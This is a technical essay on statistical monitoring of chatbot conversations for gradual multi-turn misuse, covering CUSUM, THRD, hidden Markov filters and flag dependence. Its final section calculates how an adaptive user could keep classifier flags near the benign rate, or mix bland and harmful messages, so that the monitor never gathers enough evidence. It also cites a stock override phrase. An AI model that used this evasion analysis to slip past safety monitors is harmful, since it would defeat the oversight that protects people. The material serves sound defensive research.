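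The proofs about CUSUM don't carry over to this system either. Each score depends on the whole conversation so far, so successive scores partly count the same evidence again. In the standard test, an ordinary observation lowers the total on average, but here, because the benign average is subtracted, a benign turn leaves the total unchanged on average before any restart at zero. Over a long enough conversation, random variation will therefore tend to carry the total past any fixed threshold. The conversations in the largest collection average only about five turns, too few for this to show.

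Graded signals can also perform badly if their weights are poorly chosen. Mishra and colleagues combined three of them with fixed weights: how far the conversation had drifted from its original topic, how much sensitive information the model had disclosed, and whether it was refusing less often. Among conversations with eight user turns each, the combined score ranked a misuse conversation above a benign one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For one type of misuse it did far worse than guessing, because the benign conversations, which were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, contained more names. A small neural network trained on these signals and a few others reached 99%.

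Mishra and colleagues gave all their conversations the same length, which prevents a score from looking excellent just because it grows with length. In another collection, which contrasts gradual attacks with direct ones, every gradual attack had three user turns and every direct attack had one, so counting turns was enough to separate them perfectly.

*THRD* uses a language model to supply the graded scores. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have the model rate the risk of each user message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and whether its previous reply might help someone do harm. The score for turn i is

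F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] · √(αh² + βr²),

where R is the rating of the current message, and h and r are positive if the judgments carried over from the previous turn were unfavorable and zero if they were not. The constants α and β set how much each judgment counts. The history counts fully when the current message has a rating of 1, half when it has a rating of 3, and not at all at 5, where the message is damning by itself. The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. Above 2.0 it answers with safety constraints, and above 3.5 it refuses this message and every later one.

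In tests with two automated multi-turn attacks on two small models, the attack success rate fell from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. Ma and colleagues tried seven ways of weighting and combining the judgments, and the choice made little difference, with attacks succeeding less than 2% of the time in every version. In a separate test, removing the judgment about the conversation's history raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26%. THRD gets most of its memory by having a model reread the conversation, which adds 15 to 22 seconds per turn. Letting the system answer again after a refusal raised the attack success rate to 5.2%, which supports keeping an alarm on once a score has crossed the threshold.

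The effect on benign users is less clear. Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on single harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where the rate rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models. They did not measure the rate on long benign conversations. Their trend penalty applies even when the score stays level for three turns, as it would in many ordinary chats, and one mistaken refusal permanently ends the conversation.

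## When the next state depends on more than the present one

The filter relies on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. For hidden states x₁, x₂, …, this means

P(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁) = P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁).

### Markov states and non-Markov flags

The Markov assumption applies to the hidden states, not to the flags. In the running example, earlier flags help predict the next one even when the latest is known. After the flags 1 1 1 0, the probability of a flag on turn 5 is 0.30, but after 0 0 0 0 it is 0.07, although both sequences end in 0. The three early flags matter because they are evidence about the hidden state on turn 4.

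This confusion affects an objection that Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) raise in *DeepContext*, which introduces their neural-network detector. They describe current defenses as functions of the user's latest message and the reply before it. They argue that such defenses assume the Markov property, by which they mean that the current turn contains enough information to judge safety. Attackers who split a request into harmless pieces make that assumption false.

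The objection is correct about detectors that use only the latest turn, but it does not apply to a hidden Markov model, which also uses earlier turns. The remedy in *DeepContext* has the same structure as the model's filter. The detector computes a new internal state from the old one and the latest message, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ), just as the filter computes pₜ from pₜ₋₁ and yₜ.

The detector's state has 2,048 numbers and the filter's has one, so the detector can carry more information forward. Suppose a harmful task has three parts, and the danger lies in having all of them. To judge the next request, a detector would need a record of which of the eight possible combinations of parts the user already has. A two-state model can record that something looked risky, but not what it was. A state that contained all the relevant history would satisfy the Markov assumption, so the doubt is whether the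 states "ordinary" and "risky" capture enough of that history.

One way to test for longer memory is to fit a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. With two states, it has four transition probabilities instead of two. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues did this in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) for conversations between two copies of a language model that started on opposite sides of a question. They recorded whether the copies agreed in each of ten rounds, then predicted the share of conversations in agreement at each point. The average error was 7.1 percentage points for the first-order chain, 6.3 for the second-order chain and 12.2 for a constant share. Most of the improvement over a constant share therefore came from the first step of memory. But this is a fairly weak test, because chains that produce quite different individual histories can have the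 same average curve. The researchers could also observe agreement directly in each round, which is not possible with a user's purpose.

### What the basic model rules out

If a risky user has the same chance of leaving on every turn, the length D of a risky spell must follow a geometric distribution:

P(D = d) = a(R,O) · [1 − a(R,O)]^(d−1).

With a(R,O) = 0.05, spells last 20 turns on average, but the most probable length is one turn. About 23% of spells end within five turns, and 13% last more than 40. This distribution poorly describes a plan with a typical length. Someone who needs answers to twelve questions will usually take somewhat more than twelve turns and will rarely stop after one.

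The running example also uses the same transition probabilities at turn 2 and turn 50. This assumption, called time homogeneity, is separate from the Markov property, since a chain can be Markov while its probabilities change. It may well fail in chat, because someone who arrives with a harmful purpose will often show it early. Users who are still ordinary at turn 50 are therefore probably a safer group than users who are ordinary at turn 2.

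The basic model leaves out the assistant's replies, so it treats a user who has just received a refusal as exactly as likely to change state as one who has received a full answer. But *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, the conversation reached a dead end in which the user either escalated or stopped. Those outcomes have opposite implications for risk, so it isn't obvious which way a refusal should shift the transition probabilities.

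### How quickly old flags lose their weight

The probability of return to the ordinary state has a large effect once the flags stop. The eight-turn example ended at a risk of 0.966. Starting from there, unflagged turns lower the probability as follows:

| Unflagged turns | Return allowed | Risky state never left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
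| 7 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Both columns start from the same value, so any difference between them comes from the later turns. If the company had used the version without return for every turn, the risk after the nine unflagged turns would have been 0.61.

When return is possible, the prediction step would lower the probability even if the classifier were switched off. After k turns without any observations, the probability would be

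π∞ + (p − π∞)·λᵏ, with λ = 1 − a(O,R) − a(R,O),

where p is the starting value and π∞ is the long-run share of risky turns. Here λ is 0.93 and π∞ is 0.29, so nine turns without observations would bring 0.966 down to 0.64.

Bengio and Frasconi proved in *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* that the influence of an early state fades at a geometric rate like this in any chain whose states can all reach one another, except chains that cycle with a fixed period. The fading is slow only when the transition probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the running example, knowing the state on turn 1 changes the prediction for turn 51 by less than 3 percentage points. The change would be 99 points if risky users never switched back and other users turned risky with a more realistic probability of 0.0002 per turn. Bengio and Frasconi also showed that the same fading makes long-range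 patterns hard to learn, because the EM algorithm passes information backwards through the same transition matrices.

Which column is right depends on what the user is doing. If someone who asked about poisons has moved on and spent nine turns planning a holiday, 0.09 is the more sensible number for deciding whether to release the next reply. But suppose the user has only set the project aside and returns to it on the tenth turn, which is flagged. The version with return then gives 0.49, and the version without return gives 0.83, which is closer to the truth. The two conversations had identical flags until that turn, so no single value of a(R,O) can be right for both. Some users may take such breaks on purpose.

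A pause when the user sends nothing is easier to handle. The filter counts turns, not time, so a user who comes back after three weeks starts from 0.966, reduced by one prediction step. This is reasonable if the user picks up the same task, since silence is little evidence that their purpose has changed. A company could count idle days as turns without observations, but only in the version with return, because otherwise the estimated risk of an idle account would slowly rise.

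To distinguish a change of subject from a continued project, the company needs more than flags. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, provide some evidence that the subject matters, although they studied chatbots' conduct, not users' purposes. They asked three open models series of questions from two collections of harmful requests. The models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal, but only about 30% of the time after an answer. This persistence weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighboring ones were unrelated. Part of it would occur even in a chatbot with no memory, because similar questions tend to get similar treatment. Still, the result suggests setting a higher probability of return when the topic changes, which a program could measure from the similarity of successive messages.

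### Four shapes of risk in simulated conversations

There is little public data on how misuse develops turn by turn, but one large audit followed a related risk. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play 30 users, each with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each user talked to nine chatbots three times each, for at most ten turns per conversation. Another language model scored every turn of the 810 conversations for how concerning the chatbot's conduct was, on a scale of 1 to 10.

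The researchers then grouped the conversations by the course of these scores and found four shapes:

- Low risk: the scores hardly rose.
- Gradual escalation: they climbed over many turns.
- Early escalation: they rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- Recovery: they rose and then fell.

A two-state chain can easily produce three of these patterns. A low-risk conversation stays in the ordinary state, early escalation is a quick move to the risky state, and recovery is a move to the risky state and back. A chain that cannot leave the risky state could not produce recovery. Gradual escalation is harder to interpret because the published curves are averages. Each conversation in a two-state model can only jump between states, but the average of many conversations that jump at different turns rises smoothly.

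If individual conversations do escalate, the company could add a middle state for probing and allow moves only between neighboring states. Bartolucci and colleagues describe transition matrices restricted this way in their overview. With one flag per turn, this three-state model has nine parameters, compared with eleven if every move is allowed.

The four shapes are more a convenient summary than naturally distinct groups. The researchers chose the number of groups using a measure that equals 1 when groups are perfectly separated, and it peaked at only 0.32. Most conversations stopped before turn 10, often because the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, and the researchers filled the missing turns with the last score. When they let these conversations continue instead, 83.5% kept their shape.

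The audit doesn't measure how often misuse takes each course, because its simulated users were vulnerable people and its scores measured the chatbots' failings. Its experiment on replies is more useful for a misuse model. In about 500 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one, then continued both versions with newly generated user messages and replies. Over the next five turns, scores averaged 0.41 points lower in the version with the safer reply, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading.

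The effect is small on a ten-point scale, but the two versions at first differed only in that reply, so the reply must have caused it. This contradicts a model in which replies don't influence what follows. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came through the user, because the chatbot also reads its own earlier replies and tends to continue in the same manner.

### Transitions that depend on the last reply

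An input-output hidden Markov model has a separate transition matrix for each kind of input. If rₜ₋₁ is the kind of reply the assistant gave on the previous turn, the prediction step becomes

qₜ = a(R,R | rₜ₋₁)·pₜ₋₁ + a(O,R | rₜ₋₁)·(1 − pₜ₋₁),

and the correction step stays the same. Bengio and Frasconi, in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, introduced the model and showed how to fit it with the EM algorithm. When the inputs fall into a few categories, the re-estimation formula barely changes. To estimate the matrix for refusals, the company adds up the expected transitions only over turns that follow a refusal. The model still has one step of memory, but it is no longer homogeneous, because the transition probabilities vary with the replies.

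Suppose the risk is 0.966 and the next turn has no flag. With the usual 5% chance that a risky user stops being risky, the risk falls to 0.88. If the assistant has just refused and 20% of risky users give up after a refusal, it falls to 0.68. If refusals make users persist and only 1% give up, it falls only to 0.93. An unflagged turn after a refusal can therefore be fairly reassuring or almost meaningless, depending on the share of risky users who give up, which the company would have to estimate.

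Distinguishing refusals from answers adds two parameters, for a total of seven. A third category for partial answers adds two more. Similar models exist for other kinds of conversation. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) models a client in counselling. The hidden state is the client's stage of readiness to change, and the transition probabilities depend on the therapist's last action.

The flag rates could depend on the reply too. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025), which models machine wear, recommends using the same observation probabilities for every action when the actions mainly affect the transitions. In chat, the reply may also affect the observations, because a classifier that reads it will sometimes flag a refusal for discussing harmful content. But Bartolucci and colleagues advise against letting outside variables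 affect both the transitions and the observations, since the resulting model is hard to interpret and often awkward to fit. A cleaner solution is to use only the flag on the user's message and let the reply affect the transitions.

Assistants refuse risky users more often than ordinary ones, so a refusal is evidence about the user. If the assistant refuses 30% of risky turns and 2% of ordinary ones, a refusal is 15 times as probable in the risky state. The input-output model ignores this evidence because it treats the reply as an external input. The company could also treat the refusal as a second observation with its own rate in each state, which adds two parameters. It would then have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, because a refusal and a flag are often reactions to the same words.

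### Spells with a typical length

A hidden semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of durations. As *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2012) explains, the model draws a duration when a user enters a state, keeps the user there until that time runs out, and only then moves the user to another state. For the filter, it helps to express this as the probability of leaving after exactly d turns, given that the spell has lasted that long:

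h(d) = P(D = d) / P(D ≥ d).

In the ordinary model, h(d) is always 0.05. With other distributions, the filter has to store a separate probability for each possible length of the current risky spell, and multiply each by 1 − h(d) when it moves to the next turn. This restores the Markov property by using a larger set of states, in which each risky state also includes how long the spell has lasted.

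The added flexibility can require few or no extra parameters. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) gives the count for a model with K states as (K − 1) + K(K − 2), plus the parameters of the duration distributions. With two states, the K(K − 2) term is zero because a user who leaves one state can only go to the other. A shifted Poisson distribution, which starts at one turn and has a single parameter, leaves the total at five. If spells last 20 turns on average, this distribution makes a spell of five turns or fewer almost impossible, whereas the geometric distribution gives it a probability of 23%. A negative binomial distribution for the risky state includes the shifted Poisson and the geometric as special or limiting cases, and brings the total to six.

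*Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (2019) describes a way to get a similar result with ordinary software. The analyst replaces the risky state with several copies, all with the same flag rate, that users must pass through in order. With five copies and a 25% chance of moving on from each, a spell still lasts 20 turns on average but never fewer than five. On the eight flags of the running example, this version ends with a 0.987 probability of the risky state. After five unflagged turns the probability is still 0.70, compared with 0.37 in the basic model, and after nine it falls to 0.22.

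Conversations often stop in the middle of a spell, so the company only knows that the spell's length D was at least d turns. It should then use P(D ≥ d) in the likelihood instead of P(D = d), or it will underestimate how long misuse lasts. When a conversation continues an earlier session, a spell may already have been under way when the record began, so the model needs a separate distribution for the time remaining.

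### Rates that change during a conversation

The simplest way to let the transition probabilities vary with time is to use one matrix up to a chosen turn and another afterwards, as the criminologists did for age bands. This adds two parameters. A smoother alternative uses the logarithm of the odds:

ln[aₜ(O,R) / (1 − aₜ(O,R))] = δ₀ + δ₁·t.

With δ₁ = −0.029, a transition probability of 0.02 at turn 2 would fall to about 0.005 at turn 50. Using the same formula for the return transition adds another parameter. When the probabilities change by turn in this way, the maximization step has no closed-form solution, so the software has to search for the best values on every round of EM. Estimating a separate transition matrix for every turn would add far more parameters, 76 for conversations of 40 turns.

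The rate at which ordinary users turn risky can fall over time even if each user's own rate stays constant. Suppose 1% of users turn risky with probability 0.2 on each turn and the rest never do. If everyone starts out ordinary, the rate among users who are still ordinary is 0.002 at turn 2 but only about 0.00004 at turn 20, because nearly all of the first group have already turned risky. A model with time-varying rates would fit this decline, but it would give every user the same rate at a given turn. The mixed model would describe the cause, which is that users belong to fixed types with different rates.

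Reply-dependent transitions are probably the best of these repairs to try first, because a company has an exact record of its assistant's replies and the rewriting experiment shows that replies can affect what comes next. The copies of the risky state add no parameters, but their advantage depends on misuse having a typical length, which a company should check in labelled conversations before relying on them.

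## When flags are not independent evidence

In the running example, each flag multiplies the odds of the risky state by 8, whether it is the user's first flag or the fifth. This is correct only if local independence (also called conditional independence) holds, so that earlier flags add nothing once the state xₜ is known:

P(yₜ | xₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = b(yₜ | xₜ).

Real data often violate this assumption, according to *Beyond Local Independence* (2026), a paper on models that sort people into hidden classes by their answers to a set of questions. Several features of conversations make a violation likely.

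### How conversations break the assumption

Some phrases and subjects trigger a classifier regardless of the user's intent. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, found in its error analysis that openings such as "ignore all previous instructions" triggered a flag even when the rest of the request was benign. A user who keeps such an opening in a template will probably be flagged each time they paste it. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect people in real chat logs, found two variants of one role-play template whose moderation scores differed by no more than 0.002.

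Subjects recur in the same way. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, extracted 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat and found that 43.5% were sexually explicit or similar, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. Many writers reuse a prompt and change only a character or a plot point. When the researchers matched each edited prompt to the earlier one it most resembled, 94.2% of the matches were in a different conversation. That share is high partly because they excluded requests to revise a story within a conversation. Still, a filter that follows an account across conversations would repeatedly receive much the same text.

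A second cause is a classifier that reads earlier messages, as some newer safety classifiers do. The one in *CompanionSafe* (2026) judges an AI companion's latest reply together with the dialogue before it. Its training examples stop either just before the first unsafe reply or immediately after it, so none includes a harmless reply that follows an unsafe one. The classifier may therefore keep flagging a conversation after the replies are harmless again. One bad reply on turn 5 could then produce flags on turns 5, 6 and 7.

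Refusals are a third cause, because people often respond to them by asking again in similar words. Of 739 pairs of similar prompts in one group in *RAW*, 455 were almost word-for-word repeats. The pairs were selected for similarity, so this doesn't show how common resending is. *Dependent Latent Class Models* (2022) describes the same problem in surveys, where answers to a repeated question may depend on each other even among people of the same class. Benign users rephrase too. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark for overcautious chatbots, simulates some who make their harmless purpose clearer when they ask again, though such requests may still be flagged.

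### The cost of double counting

Suppose the same words cause flags on two turns. The filter multiplies the odds by 8 × 8 = 64, but the evidence only justifies multiplying them by 8. After a long clean record, the second flag should leave the probability at about 0.3 instead of raising it to 0.77.

*Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (Langley and Sage, 2013) shows the same error in a formula. The naive Bayesian classifier multiplies the probabilities of an item's features as if they were independent within each class. If one feature is an exact copy of another, its probability is squared in the product, so it has twice the influence it should.

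Most repeated flags are only partly redundant. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report on weighing evidence about consciousness, recalls Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be slightly better evidence than two copies of one paper, but worse than two independent reports. A flag on a reworded request is like the second newspaper. Its correct likelihood ratio is

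P(y₂ = 1 | y₁ = 1, R) / P(y₂ = 1 | y₁ = 1, O).

If 70% of risky users and 50% of ordinary users get another flag right after the first, the second flag multiplies the odds that a user is risky by 1.4, and the two flags together multiply those odds by about 11.

If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, it must flag an exact repeat of a flagged message, so the ratio is 1. The decision to resend may still be evidence. If risky users resend a refused message twice as often as ordinary users do, resending doubles the odds that the user is risky. Corll's formula gives repetition much more weight, since its bonus for near-identical messages is enough to block the request. Whether this is too much weight depends on how often ordinary users repeat themselves.

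Unflagged turns can be redundant too. If one harmless-sounding cover story prevents the classifier from flagging anything for ten turns, the filter treats those turns as ten separate pieces of evidence for innocence and divides the odds of misuse by about 100.

These errors may not cancel out even if a company uses the filtered probability only as a score, because the amount of repetition varies a lot between conversations. A writer who pastes one suspicious phrase ten times would rank above a misuser who draws four flags for four different reasons. There is still some reason to think the errors could cancel out, since Langley and Sage note that the naive Bayesian classifier performs well on many problems whose features seem strongly dependent.

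### The limit set by benign look-alikes

Even perfectly independent flags would not be enough if some benign users draw them as often as misusers do. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is misusing the model, and 2 in 100 are novelists, nurses or security staff whose messages draw flags at the same rate. Any sequence of flags is then equally probable in both groups, so look-alikes outnumber misusers by 200 to 1 however many flags arrive. The probability of misuse can never exceed

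0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.02) ≈ 0.5%.

A model with only two states, misuse and non-misuse, has no separate state for these look-alikes. The table gives the probability of misuse after 20 turns, assuming that flag rates are 0.40 for misusers and look-alikes and 0.05 for everyone else, and that no user changes state.

| Flags in 20 turns | Two-state model | Look-alikes included |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
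| 6 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 87% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.5% |

Eight flags is the average for a misuser, and also for a novelist. The two-state model would report near certainty about both.

The error comes from an incomplete list of states. Bayes' rule divides the probability among only the listed states, so if "novelist" is missing, its share goes to misuse. McClintock, Langrock and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* that too coarse a set of states can hide or misclassify distinct ones.

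Leaving out the look-alikes also breaks local independence. With the numbers above, a benign user is flagged on 5.7% of turns. The chance of a flag on the next turn rises to 9.9% after one flag and nearly 40% after four in a row, because each flag makes the user more likely to be a novelist. Flags in the "ordinary" group as a whole are therefore not independent, even if each novelist's flags are.

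The 2% figure is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high. Explicit story requests made up about 4.7% of the WildChat prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues examined, and role play and creative writing caused many of the false alarms in Corll's test. A classifier for weapons or hacking would flag few of these stories, so the harmless messages that cause false alarms differ from one kind of classifier to another.

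The limit disappears if misusers are flagged even slightly more often than look-alikes, but this helps little in practice. With flag rates of 0.40 and 0.30, each turn of misuse adds on average 0.023 nats of evidence against the look-alike explanation. Overcoming odds of 200 to 1 takes 5.3 nats, or about 235 turns.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to discount the evidence by raising every likelihood ratio to a power w between 0 and 1. Speech engineers have long done something similar. Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, explain that recognizers based on hidden Markov models treat successive slices of sound as independent given the state, an assumption known to be false. Practical systems compensate by giving extra weight to the language model, which judges how plausible a sequence of words is. This has the same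 effect as discounting the sound. When the researchers generated artificial speech with independent slices, the usual weight was too high, so the discount has to fit the data.

With w = 0.5, two flags multiply the odds by 8 instead of 64, which is right if the flags have the same cause but too little if they have separate causes. The eight-turn example (0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1) would end at 0.67 instead of 0.97. Because w is a single number, a modest set of labelled conversations is enough to choose it. But discounting doesn't solve the problem of look-alikes. A novelist's estimated probability of misuse would still approach 1, after about twice as many flags.

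Flag rates that depend on the previous flag are more precise. Bartolucci and colleagues describe this in their overview as adding the previous response to the variables that predict the present one, and the forward recursion still works. Suppose the rates are:

| Previous turn | Flag rate, ordinary | Flag rate, risky | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 0.026 | 0.20 | 7.6 |
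| Flagged | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 |

Users who stay in one state still draw flags on 5% or 40% of turns in the long run, depending on the state. But three flags in a row after an unflagged turn now multiply the odds by about 15, compared with 512 in the basic model. The eight-turn example ends at 0.88 and never reaches the 0.9 threshold, which the basic filter crossed on turn 6.

In *Autoregressive hidden Markov models for high-resolution animal movement data*, Stoye, Hoyer and Langrock (2024) tested the same idea on simulated animal tracks. When observations depended on earlier ones, modelling that dependence raised the share of correctly identified states from about 91% to 95%. Modelling one step of dependence gave most of the benefit even when the true dependence went back three steps, and it did little harm when there was no dependence. However, these tracks had 2,000 observations, each with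 two continuous measurements. On tracks of 100 observations without any dependence, the software found the best fit in 94% of runs for the basic model and 86% for the model with one step of dependence.

A model with direct dependence between flags would be harder to fit. Direct dependence and a long-lasting state both produce runs of flags, and telling them apart requires longer conversations. A company with many conversations of 20 turns or more could probably estimate the two extra parameters, but one whose users mostly leave after three questions could not. Adding this dependence also fails to separate novelists from misusers, since both repeat themselves.

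Adding a fixed user type to the model, alongside the changing state, deals with the look-alikes more directly. In the mixed latent Markov model of Bartolucci and colleagues, flag rates depend only on the state, so a novelist would appear to start in the high-flag state and stay there. A better version gives each type its own flag rates, so a user can be ordinary and still draw many flags. Pohle and colleagues recommend something similar for animals that differ in their usual speed, with each animal's rate drawn from a common distribution to keep the number of parameters small.

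This version needs long account histories. After 100 ordinary turns, a company would know a user's normal flag rate to within about 10 percentage points and could notice a clear rise above it. It would miss a novelist who started misusing the AI without drawing more flags. It also couldn't tell a novelist from someone who has misused the AI since the first message, because both have a high and steady flag rate. Flags alone don't show how many of these users are misusers, so reviewers would have to read a sample of their conversations. The hidden Markov model would then correctly give each of these users a 0.5% probability of misuse, which avoids falsely accusing the novelists but doesn't detect the misusers.

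Using several categories of flag can separate some of these people. Suppose misusers and novelists both draw flags on 40% of turns, but three quarters of the misusers' flags are for illicit advice, compared with a quarter of the novelists'. An illicit-advice flag is then three times as probable from a misuser. Five such flags, if they are independent and no others arrive, raise the odds that a user is a misuser from 1:200 to 243:200. This is the only one of the four repairs that can raise the limit, and moderation tools already return the categories. The company still needs labelled conversations from both groups to estimate the rates. Categories also can't separate groups that draw the same mix of flags, as a nurse who asks about overdoses and a poisoner may.

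Double counting can also return within a single turn, because one violent sentence may set off several categories. The company can avoid this by recording one outcome per turn, such as "no flag", "illicit advice" or "other". Bartolucci and colleagues describe a more flexible method that estimates how strongly responses recorded on the same occasion (here, flags on the same turn) are associated. The company could also drop redundant categories. Langley and Sage built a classifier that adds features one at a time as long as accuracy on the training data doesn't fall. It improved on naive Bayes, which uses every feature, in three of six test problems and matched it in the others.

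### Checking the assumption on held-out conversations

A fitted model predicts how strongly flags k turns apart should be correlated. For two states, once the share of risky turns has settled, the prediction is

ρₖ = [b(1|R) − b(1|O)]² · π∞(1 − π∞) · λᵏ / [μ(1 − μ)],

where π∞ is the long-run share of risky turns, μ is the overall flag rate and λ = 1 − a(O,R) − a(R,O). The running example gives 0.18 at lag 1, 0.14 at lag 5 and 0.09 at lag 10. The company can compute the same correlations in conversations it did not use for fitting. It should subtract the overall flag rate from each flag, because subtracting each conversation's own average would remove the differences between users.

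The lags at which the prediction fails help identify the cause. Rephrasing and repeated words should raise the correlation between flags mainly at the first few lags, while fixed differences between users raise it at every lag. In the look-alike example, where nobody changes state, the correlation is about 0.045 whether the flags are one turn apart or fifty.

Many conversations are too short for the shares to settle. McClintock and colleagues suggest simulating data from the fitted model and comparing the correlations in the simulated and real data, which also works for short conversations if the simulated ones have the same lengths. In their example, the movements of a bird of prey, the real correlations were higher than the model predicted at both short and long lags. They could not tell whether the mismatch came from the Markov assumption or from conditional independence. The software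 described in *hmmTMB* (2022) makes this kind of comparison for any statistic the analyst chooses, such as the longest run of flags.

Forecast errors provide another check. Before each turn, the filter implies a probability of a flag, and the error is

eₜ = yₜ − [b(1|R)·qₜ + b(1|O)·(1 − qₜ)].

Errors from an adequate model should not be correlated over time, as *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models using Stan* (2018) explains for a similar measure. If a flag to which the filter assigned a low probability tends to precede another such flag, the model is missing some dependence.

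These checks concern only the pattern of flags, so a model can pass them all and still have a "risky" state that consists of novelists. Labelled conversations allow a more direct test. When reviewers have marked two consecutive turns as ordinary, the second should be flagged at the same rate whether or not the first was flagged. In the look-alike example, the rate is 9.9% after a flag and 5.4% otherwise. Mislabelled turns can produce a similar gap, so reviewers should recheck some of the flagged turns. In *GLiGuard*'s error analysis, many apparent false alarms had debatable labels.

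A company can measure how much the dependence raises the false-alarm rate with a method from Wegmann and Gillick. They replaced each slice of speech with one drawn at random from all the slices assigned to the same state, which kept the sequence of states but made the slices independent. A company could do the same with the flags on ordinary turns, then run the filter on both the real and the resampled conversations. If the false-alarm rate is 3% on the real conversations and 0.5% on the resampled ones, dependence accounts for the other 2.5 percentage points. This comparison is more useful than a significance test, because with a million conversations even a harmless departure from independence will be statistically significant.

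## Users who adapt to the detector

Stock phrases and innocent look-alikes mislead the filter. Some users will also try to mislead it because they know that companies watch for misuse.

A user who adapts is a different problem from a badly fitted model. If the company has set the flag rate in the risky state to 40% but real misusers draw flags on only 15% of turns, it can correct the rate using confirmed cases and expect the correction to last. An adaptive user can respond to the correction by drawing even fewer flags, so the true rate depends on the user's choices and can change after every refit.

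### Evidence per turn at a low flag rate

Suppose a misuser keeps the flag rate down to 0.07, when ordinary users have a rate of 0.05. Even if the company sets both rates correctly in its detector, each turn supplies on average only

0.07 × ln(0.07/0.05) + 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.95) ≈ 0.0038 nats

of evidence, compared with 0.556 nats at a flag rate of 0.40. Evidence of 1000 to 1 then takes about 1,800 turns to collect instead of 12. Few people ever send that many messages in one conversation.

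If the detector still assumes a flag rate of 0.40 for risky turns, a user who is misusing the AI only has to keep their actual flag rate below about 0.18 for the average turn to count as evidence against misuse. At a rate of 0.07, the average turn lowers the log odds of misuse by 0.28.

When the misuser's rate exceeds the benign rate b by only a small amount δ, the evidence per turn is roughly

δ² / [2b(1 − b)].

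Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of turns the detector needs, because δ is squared. At a flag rate of 0.06, it needs about 7,000 turns to accumulate evidence of 1000 to 1.

### The square-root law of covert communication

Engineers know this effect from studying hidden radio signals. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, considered a sender who wants to reach a receiver without a warden noticing the transmission. Both the receiver and the warden hear the signal through random noise. The warden raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a real transmission with probability β, and guessing at random gives α + β = 1. Bash and colleagues proved that the sender can keep this sum above 1 − ε, for any ε > 0, while sending a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If the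 number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

The same arithmetic applies to flags. Suppose a user makes k harmful requests at random points among n turns, and each has a flag rate of 0.40, while the other turns have the benign rate of 0.05. The average flag rate then exceeds the benign rate by 0.35·k/n, and the total evidence over n turns is about 1.3·k²/n. Keeping that total at 0.02 nats holds α + β at 0.9 or more. The number of harmful requests this allows grows only with the square root of n, from about one in 100 turns to 12 in 10,000.

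The premises of the law hold only partly in chat. The law assumes noise, and chat has it because the classifier flags some ordinary messages. If it never did, a single flag would expose a misuser. Bash and colleagues also assume that the sender and receiver share a secret, but a misuser doesn't need one because the same person makes the requests and reads the answers. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* describes a similar result for discrete channels, where the secret is unnecessary if the receiver has a better channel than the warden.

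<br>

The law does not hold for every kind of channel, as *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) also points out, and it may not hold for flags. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved a version for discrete channels. It requires that no mixture of transmitted signals could produce what the warden observes when nobody transmits. Yes-or-no flags can easily violate this condition. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of certain very bland messages and 40% of harmful ones. A mixture of 90% bland messages and 10% harmful ones has a flag rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, which is no higher than the benign rate. If their order is random, the flags contain almost no evidence of misuse, and the number of harmful requests can grow in proportion to n.

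Differences between ordinary users also help the misuser. The law assumes that the warden knows the noise exactly, but if many ordinary users have flag rates of 0.07, a misuser with that rate will not stand out no matter how many turns they take. But the sender in the theorem needs to know how much noise there is, and a chatbot user normally doesn't see their own flags or anyone else's.

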